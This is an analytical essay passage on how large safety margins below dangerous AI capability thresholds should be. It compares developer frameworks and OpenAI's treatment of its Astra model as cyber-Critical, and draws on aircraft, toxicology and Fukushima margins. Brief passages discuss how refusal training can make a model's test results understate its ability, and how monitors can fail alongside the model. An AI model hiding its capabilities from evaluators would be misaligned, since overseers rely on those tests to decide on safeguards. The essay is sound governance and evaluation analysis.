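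In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is rated Critical if, without a person guiding each step, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. It is also rated Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

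The High and Critical levels need different margins. OpenAI can test a finished model to avoid releasing one at High without safeguards. For Critical, testing at that point is too late, because the safeguards must be in place before the model reaches the level. OpenAI would have to predict a model's capabilities, or set a cutoff well below Critical and test during training.

On 7 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios, a significant number of research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity were still on hold later that month. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes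 it as the first model the company has placed at that level.

OpenAI acted on the earlier, uncertain finding and introduced stricter controls 25 days before it reached a firm conclusion. This was a sensible precaution, but those 25 days were not a margin below the threshold, because Astra may already have been Critical on 7 August. OpenAI may have been developing it for some time without the safeguards that level requires. It is hard to know how long, because the model could have gained the ability well before anyone tested for it.

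OpenAI had also taken a precaution at the lower level in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology without definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. So both OpenAI and Anthropic have acted when they could not rule out danger. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, and until it finishes, outsiders won't know whether it will make this practice a rule or add a margin for Critical.

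### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds *critical capability levels*. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned to design "early warning evaluations" with an adequate safety buffer but did not say how large the buffer would be.

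OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every twofold increase, compared with fourfold for Anthropic and sixfold for Google DeepMind. The three companies' models were broadly similar and seem unlikely to have needed such different schedules, so the numbers were probably rough judgements. A longer interval also needs a larger buffer. Anthropic's sixfold buffer would have left no margin if the company had tested at Google DeepMind's interval.

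In the 2025 versions of its framework, Google DeepMind called the early-warning point an *alert threshold*, which a model should reach before the critical level. This worked as intended at least once, in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one of the cybersecurity levels but Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards.

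An alert threshold gives a developer time to prepare without treating every warning as proof of danger. Google DeepMind's framework does not specify how far its alert threshold is from the critical level, so outsiders can't judge whether there will be enough time. A developer could check this by recording how long its models take to get from the alert threshold to the critical level.

### What independent reviewers think of the frameworks

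In 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The most common gaps included the lack of a quantitative limit on acceptable risk and of a threshold for pausing development.

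Without a limit on acceptable risk, a developer has no principled way to choose a margin. A developer that will accept a one-in-ten chance of missing a dangerous model needs a smaller margin than one that will accept only a one-in-a-thousand chance. SaferAI's scores are a better guide to what companies have written down than to how safely they operate, since a company can do more than a vague policy requires or break a precise one.

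GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its review of Anthropic's rewritten framework, that frameworks like this one have become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The loss of specific commitments in the rewrite therefore matters beyond Anthropic, because lawmakers who require a company to publish its framework may get only what the company chooses to put in it.

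Mowshowitz is more critical, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He says the new version's fundamental design principle is flexibility, though he expects the policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does. Flexibility helps when tests go out of date within months, but it also lets the developer decide how cautious to be when it has most to gain from a release. A margin fixed in advance would limit that choice.

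### Numbers, principles and neither

Of these documents, only Anthropic's first policy gives a number for the margin itself.

| Document | What it gives | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | A number | Cutoffs about sixfold below the level of concern, with tests at every fourfold increase |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | A principle | Models must be "sufficiently far below" a threshold, or stronger safeguards apply |
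| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | A principle, for one threshold | Expected acceleration of AI research counts as well as observed acceleration |
| Google DeepMind, first version (2024) | A principle | An adequate buffer, with tests at every sixfold increase |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 versions | A principle | Alert thresholds that models should reach before critical levels |
| EU code of practice (2025) | A principle | A margin that allows for past errors, with details in the Model Report |
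| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Neither | High and Critical levels, with no stated distance at which to act before them |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Neither | Developers must publish thresholds but need not include a margin |

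## How large a margin the record supports

Aircraft engineers and toxicologists have relied on numerical margins for decades. They chose round numbers partly by judgement, and they also depend on other precautions.

### The factor of 1.5 in aircraft structures

US regulations require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times its *limit load*, the greatest load designers expect it to meet in service. Muller and Schmid (1978), in *Factor of Safety*, describe this factor, which was not derived from theory, as a compromise based on flight experience. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, add that aircraft with about this much spare strength were already flying safely when the US Air Corps adopted the factor in the early 1930s.

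In the 1920s engineers believed the safety factor was about 2, because they compared an aircraft's strength with the loads in typical manoeuvres. But no rule kept pilots from flying harder ones. In a 1924 test, James Doolittle pulled up so sharply that the load reached 7.8 times the aircraft's weight. Its designers had allowed for 8.5 times, so the real safety factor was only 1.09. An AI developer could make the same mistake by measuring a margin from typical use of a model, when a few determined users can get much more out of it.

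Zipay and colleagues say the factor of 1.5 should cover loads above the limit, the extra bending they cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. It does not cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, variation in materials or faulty manufacturing, which engineers have to control in other ways. They consider it luck if the spare strength saves an aircraft with misdrilled holes.

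The safety factor has probably saved some aircraft. In 1985 a Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces of up to 5g, before its captain regained control. But Zipay and colleagues also list seven airliners that broke up after exceeding their limit loads between 1963 and 1991, mostly in storms or severe turbulence. These are all notable cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often the factor works.

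A better test is to calculate how safe aircraft would be if the safety factor were their only protection. Acar, Kale and Haftka, in *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety*, put the chance of structural failure in that case at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Acar, Kale and colleagues (2006), in *Structural Safety Measures for Airplanes*, give the actual rate as about 1 in 100 million per flight. In a simple model, adding cautious assumptions about materials and a test of the finished structure lowers the calculated chance to about 1 in 10 million. Backup load paths and cautious load estimates may explain the remaining difference.

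So a safety factor as small as 1.5 is enough only because engineers do so much else. They also have a strong reason to keep it small, because a larger factor adds weight. In a study of older aluminium aircraft, structural weight grew roughly as the factor to the power 0.604. If that formula holds for larger factors, designing for 2.5 instead of 1.5 would make the structure about 36% heavier.

### Tenfold factors in toxicology

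Toxicologists find the highest dose of a chemical that has no observable effect on laboratory animals, then usually divide it by 100 to get a dose they consider safe for people. One factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and the other allows for some people being more sensitive than most.

Multiplying the two tenfold factors is cautious only if each is generous. Suppose the two differences in sensitivity are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on a ratio of 1. If each factor covers 95% of cases, together they cover 99%, but if each covers only 80%, together they cover 88%. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (2013) questions the common assumption that the factors represent worst cases.

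It also examines whether the tenfold factors are enough to protect people from mixtures. If someone takes in the "safe" dose of each of ten chemicals that act on the body in the same way, the effect is like that of ten times the safe dose of one. That uses up one of the tenfold factors. Toxicologists who consider one chemical at a time would miss this, however carefully they measured each dose.

Toxicologists sometimes widen their margin by a further factor when important studies are missing, but Anthropic's sixfold buffer did not depend on the quality of its tests.

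### Margins that would have covered past errors

The historical cases include 19 estimates of size or number with a known error factor. The table shows how many of the outcomes would have stayed within each margin. Where the evidence gives a range for the error, the table uses the larger figure.

| Margin above the estimate | Outcomes within it, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 15 |
| 5 | 18 |
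| 7 | 19 |

A threefold margin would have covered most of these errors, and a fivefold one nearly all. These cases are neither typical nor independent, so the table is only a rough guide.

No margin in this table would have been large enough for the British sheep ban, which on some farms lasted 450 times as long as officials expected, or for the estimated risk of losing a space shuttle. These two errors are a reason not to apply a factor of 3 or 5 to estimates of duration or probability.

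Margins should also shrink as estimates improve. A fivefold margin on the first tsunami estimate for Fukushima Daiichi would have required protection up to 15.5 metres, close to what the plant needed. The same margin on the 2009 estimate would have required about 30 metres.

### Buffers and the interval between tests

An AI developer's buffer has to cover both a model's growth between tests and the error in the estimate of where danger begins. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a sixfold buffer in effective compute, but a model just below the cutoff at one test could have grown fourfold by the next, leaving a factor of only 6/4, or 1.5, for error. The aircraft factor is also 1.5, but Anthropic had none of the other evidence that makes 1.5 enough for an aircraft.

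In general, let $r$ be the growth in effective compute between tests, and $E$ the factor by which the developer has overestimated the compute at which a model becomes dangerous. To be sure of catching the model in time, the buffer $B$ has to satisfy

$$B \geq r \times E$$

The table shows the buffers this requires.

| Tests at every | Error of 1.5 | Error of 3 | Error of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold increase | 3 | 6 | 10 |
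| Fourfold increase | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Sixfold increase | 9 | 18 | 30 |

Anthropic's buffer would have covered a threefold error if the company had tested at every doubling. Testing twice as often protects as well as doubling the buffer does, and it doesn't require anyone to apply safeguards earlier. But the extra testing can take a long time for each model.

The formula assumes the worst timing, but the actual timing may be better. Suppose the true danger level is 2.5 times lower than estimated, which is about the typical error in the historical cases, and a model is equally likely to cross the cutoff at any point, on a logarithmic scale, between two tests. With a sixfold buffer and fourfold intervals, there is a 37% chance that the model is already dangerous when a test first shows it has crossed the cutoff.

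Incomplete testing and continued training can also use up the buffer. If testers fail to bring out improvements worth a fivefold increase in compute, which is within the range Davidson and colleagues found in 2023, a sixfold buffer shrinks to a factor of 1.2 even before the next test. If training continues while the developer runs its tests and installs safeguards, two months of delay uses up a factor of 1.44 at ninefold growth a year. A developer that reliably pauses training at the cutoff doesn't need to allow for this delay.

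### Converting margins into months

If a quantity grows by a factor of $g$ each year, a margin of $F$ lasts for

$$t = 12 \times \frac{\ln F}{\ln g} \text{ months}$$

The first two columns of the table use Anthropic's illustrative rates for normal and doubled progress, and the last uses METR's latest doubling time.

| Factor | Compute growing ninefold a year | Compute growing 81-fold a year | Time horizons doubling every 3.6 months |
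|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.2 months | 1.1 months | 2.1 months |
| 2.5 | 5.0 months | 2.5 months | 4.8 months |
| 6 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 9.3 months |
| 10 | 12.6 months | 6.3 months | 12.0 months |
| 20 | 16.4 months | 8.2 months | 15.6 months |

A sixfold buffer therefore lasts about ten months at the slower rate and five at the faster one. A developer that misjudged the dangerous time horizon by a factor of 2.5 would be off by about five months, and by a factor of 10, a year. If safeguards take six months to build, a developer that starts building them at the cutoff and keeps training needs more than a 2.5-fold margin at any of these rates.

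A fixed compute buffer gives people less time when AI progress speeds up. If the pace doubled, a developer that wants six months' warning would have to square its buffer. For example, if compute had been growing ninefold a year, the buffer would have to rise from a factor of 3 to a factor of 9.

These conversions depend on assumptions that may be wrong, including that growth is steady. Models improve in jumps, and Epoch AI estimated that one model was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws. At ninefold growth a year, seven months is a factor of 3.6, which would use up most of a sixfold buffer.

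Another assumption is that a given increase in effective compute brings a predictable increase in dangerous ability. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to track effective compute through general measures such as how well a model predicts text. A particular dangerous skill could improve much faster than those measures, or hardly at all until the model gains something else the skill requires.

The historical error factors may not apply to AI. They come from explosions, waves and epidemics, and nobody has yet compared an estimate of the capability level at which an AI model becomes dangerous with a known outcome. Errors for AI could be smaller, because developers can test their models repeatedly, or larger, because developers are estimating something that has never happened.

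### Test scores and harm

It is even harder to convert a margin into a test score, because a model with half the score doesn't have half the ability.

Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60%, and that the odds of solving a task grow with effective compute raised to a power $\beta$. A score of 60% means odds of 1.5, so the cutoff for a sixfold buffer is the score with odds of

$$\frac{1.5}{6^{\beta}}$$

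The cutoff is 38% if $\beta$ is 0.5, 20% if it is 1, and 4% if it is 2. All three give the same buffer in compute. A developer that doesn't know how steeply scores rise can't tell which cutoff to use, and at 4% it would also struggle to tell real progress from chance.

In 2023 Anthropic set its cutoff for autonomous ability at passing half of a set of tasks, and a model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries. The one-in-ten rule was a sensible allowance for later improvements. Anthropic called the 50% cutoff conservative and chose it to provide the buffer, but a 50% cutoff could correspond to a buffer of almost any size.

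Harm may not increase in proportion to ability, either. Suppose a harmful project requires ten steps, and a model succeeds at each one independently 70% of the time. It completes the whole project about 3% of the time. If its success rate per step rises to 90%, it completes the project 35% of the time, about 12 times as often. A small increase in ability could therefore greatly increase harm, just as a flood at Fukushima Daiichi could do far more damage once it rose slightly above ground level. The same increase could make almost no difference if the main obstacle is something the model can't provide, such as money or equipment.

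### Whether developers should commit to a number

The main argument for a numerical margin is that a developer can't quietly shrink it when a release is due. Outsiders can also check whether the developer kept to it.

Some proposals use very wide margins. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, tentatively suggests a hundredfold gap in risk between successive safety levels. If a model reached level 4 when its yearly risk without safeguards was 1 in 10,000, it would reach level 3 at 1 in a million. A hundredfold margin would cover some of the errors in historical probability estimates, though not the error for the space shuttle. But the developer would have to recognise a risk of 1 in a million, and the chance of a mistake in its reasoning could easily be higher than that.

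Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also want to start from risk, but they would rely less on the estimates. A developer or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, as US aviation authorities do when they limit certain catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight hours. Analysts would then work out how an ability could lead to harm and set the capability threshold where the estimated risk reaches the limit. After that, the developer would rely mainly on testing for the ability, because risk is much harder to measure.

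This approach would give developers a reason for where they set a threshold. Koessler and colleagues admit that AI risk estimates are still highly unreliable and that companies would have an incentive to produce low ones. They conclude that the estimates should inform thresholds but not determine them. The poorly justified drop in the estimated risk of the Kansas laboratory supports that conclusion.

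In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones, but nobody has comparable data or theory for human extinction caused by AI. The wide spread of estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament supports their case. A quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, at least 100 times what the least worried quarter of superforecasters gave.

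A good track record would not show which forecaster to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never reports less than 1%. That forecaster would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate one would score better.

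This is a strong objection to calculating a margin from someone's probability of extinction, but a weaker one to margins in general. A developer can set a buffer in effective compute or test more often without any such probability, and forecasts of AI ability can be checked against outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their argument to public policy and accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions.

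Their disagreement with people who favour wide margins is partly about who has the burden of proof. They think a government should justify a costly restriction to those who would bear the cost, and that a speculative estimate isn't enough to do this. Others think the developer should justify exposing the public to a danger nobody can rule out. Past errors are a reason not to treat an unreliable low estimate as proof of safety, but they don't show which side is right about the burden of proof.

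Developers can also take precautions without specifying a number. Anthropic now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe, because it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument. For now, developers mostly judge their own arguments, but Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually do so.

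*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found stronger support among experts for letting outsiders verify thresholds than for making thresholds quantitative. In autumn 2024, 166 experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds averaged 1.56, the highest of all 98. Testing at regular intervals averaged 1.41, and accounting for uncertainty 1.38. The statement that thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative averaged only 0.62, and about a third of the experts were neutral on it. The survey did not ask specifically about margins.

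Early in the shuttle programme, NASA engineers agreed that they could approve changes to certain payloads by calculation alone if they used a safety factor of 2. Those payloads had already passed strength tests. Other engineers later used the same factor to avoid testing structures that had never passed a strength test. Zipay and colleagues call this unacceptable, because a high factor can't make up for a wrong analysis.

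A numerical minimum still seems better than none, if the developer says what it covers. Developers can measure how far apart their tests are, how much better elicitation raises a score, and how fast models improve while safeguards are being built. They can include these in a buffer without claiming to know much about catastrophic risk. Based on the historical cases, a factor of 3 to 5 is a reasonable starting point for the error in the danger level itself. It would be a judgement, as the factor of 1.5 was in the 1930s, and developers should change it when they have better evidence.

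### The cost of false alarms

A wide margin means applying safeguards to some models that don't need them. With a 20-fold buffer and ninefold growth a year, a developer whose estimate was exactly right would act up to 16 months early. If its estimate was already too cautious by a factor of 4, it would act up to two years early.

Suppose that unnecessary safeguards cost $c$, that a dangerous model without them would cause a loss of $L$, and that the safeguards would prevent the whole loss. It is then worth applying them when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds

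$$p = \frac{c}{L}$$

If the loss would be 200 times the cost of the safeguards, the developer should act when the chance is above 0.5%. Nobody can measure that chance precisely, but the formula still implies that cheap safeguards should have an earlier cutoff than expensive ones. Logging what a model does and protecting its weights from theft are useful even if the model is harmless. Stopping development for a year is much more expensive, and it could help a less careful competitor.

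A single cutoff for all safeguards is therefore a poor compromise. A developer could start monitoring at a wide margin, restrict access at a narrower one, and stop training when it can no longer make a good case that the model is safe. The Castle task force also used different margins for people and buildings.

Precautions can also be hard to remove. Zipay and colleagues advise engineers against adding arbitrary uncertainty factors early in a design, because the extra weight is very expensive to remove later. Each pound removed cost $10,000 on Apollo and $50,000 on the shuttle. Britain's precautions against vCJD outlasted the forecasts behind them by many years. Developers and regulators could avoid some of this by setting a date to review each safeguard.

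Setting a threshold too high also has a drawback, which is easier to overlook because nothing happens at first. A respondent to a public consultation held alongside the expert survey warned that a threshold set too low would subject too many models to scrutiny, and one set too high would be "decorative".

### What helps against model error

The Comet, an early jet airliner, shows why a wide margin may not be enough when the test itself is wrong. TU Delft's *Design & certification approach* reports that a full-size structure lasted about 16,000 flights in a fatigue test, but two aircraft broke up in service after 1,286 and 903 flights. If engineers had divided the test result by 10, they would have allowed 1,600 flights, and both aircraft would still have crashed.

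TU Delft's *Safety Philosophies* (2018) explains that testers had first overloaded the same structure, which redistributed the stresses and relieved its weak points. When investigators tested an aircraft taken from service, it failed after about 3,000 flights. A fourfold margin on that result would have been enough, so correcting the test was more useful than applying a tenfold margin to the original result.

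Testers can make a similar mistake with AI if the model they test differs from the one people will use. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests might fail a test for an ability it has. Someone who stole the model and undid that training would have a more capable model than the test result indicated.

A comparison of aircraft safety measures supports the same conclusion. In *Comparing Effectiveness of Measures That Improve Aircraft Structural Safety*, Acar, Kale and Haftka (2007) found that reducing errors in the calculations was most effective, followed by certification tests and then an extra safety factor. The tests helped most when errors were large. The study used a simple mathematical model of one structure, so the ranking may not hold everywhere. Still, AI developers' errors are large, so they should probably put better tests ahead of wider buffers.

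Exposing people to a hazard in stages can reveal a mechanism that every calculation left out. On the first space shuttle flight, igniting the booster rockets produced pressure waves at a higher frequency than engineers expected, and the waves made the orbiter vibrate. Inspectors found a buckled strut afterward, and NASA used water to dampen the waves on later flights. The shuttle's spare strength may have helped it survive long enough for engineers to discover the problem.

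AI developers can do something similar by giving a new model to a small group before releasing it widely. This works best for harms common enough to appear in a small group. If 10,000 uses pass without serious harm, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 harmful uses a day at a million uses a day. Careful early users may never try what a malicious user would. If the first failure could be catastrophic, as with Bravo, even a small first release may be too dangerous.

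Independent reviewers may notice what the original analysts left out, as the committee at Onagawa did when it warned about earthquakes further south. The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, raised concerns about aircraft safety assessments that omitted certain structural failures and mistakes people make when interacting with a system. Outsiders can ask about such omissions without having to defend the original design.

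Reviewers need both independence and access. Under its current policy, Anthropic must choose outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, and it asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. For the required reviews, it can withhold information from them only for legal reasons. But the company still selects the reviewers, subject to approval by a separate trust. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, so two competent reviewers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

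Monitoring helps because, like the caesium tests on British sheep, it doesn't depend on the forecast being right. The NTSB report also covers the need to keep assessing critical aircraft systems throughout their service life, after regulators have approved them. AI developers can look for misuse and unexpected behaviour after release, but they need monitors that don't make the same mistakes as the model.

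All of this is of little use unless someone can act on a warning. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. This helps because a company that would run out of money during a pause has a strong reason to explain a warning away. In the 2024 survey, experts moderately agreed (average rating 0.83) that developers should pause if a model passes a capability threshold and they can't provide adequate safeguards.

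A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these options, because it can no longer control who uses the model, monitor how they use it or withdraw it. So it needs a wider margin before release than a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers.
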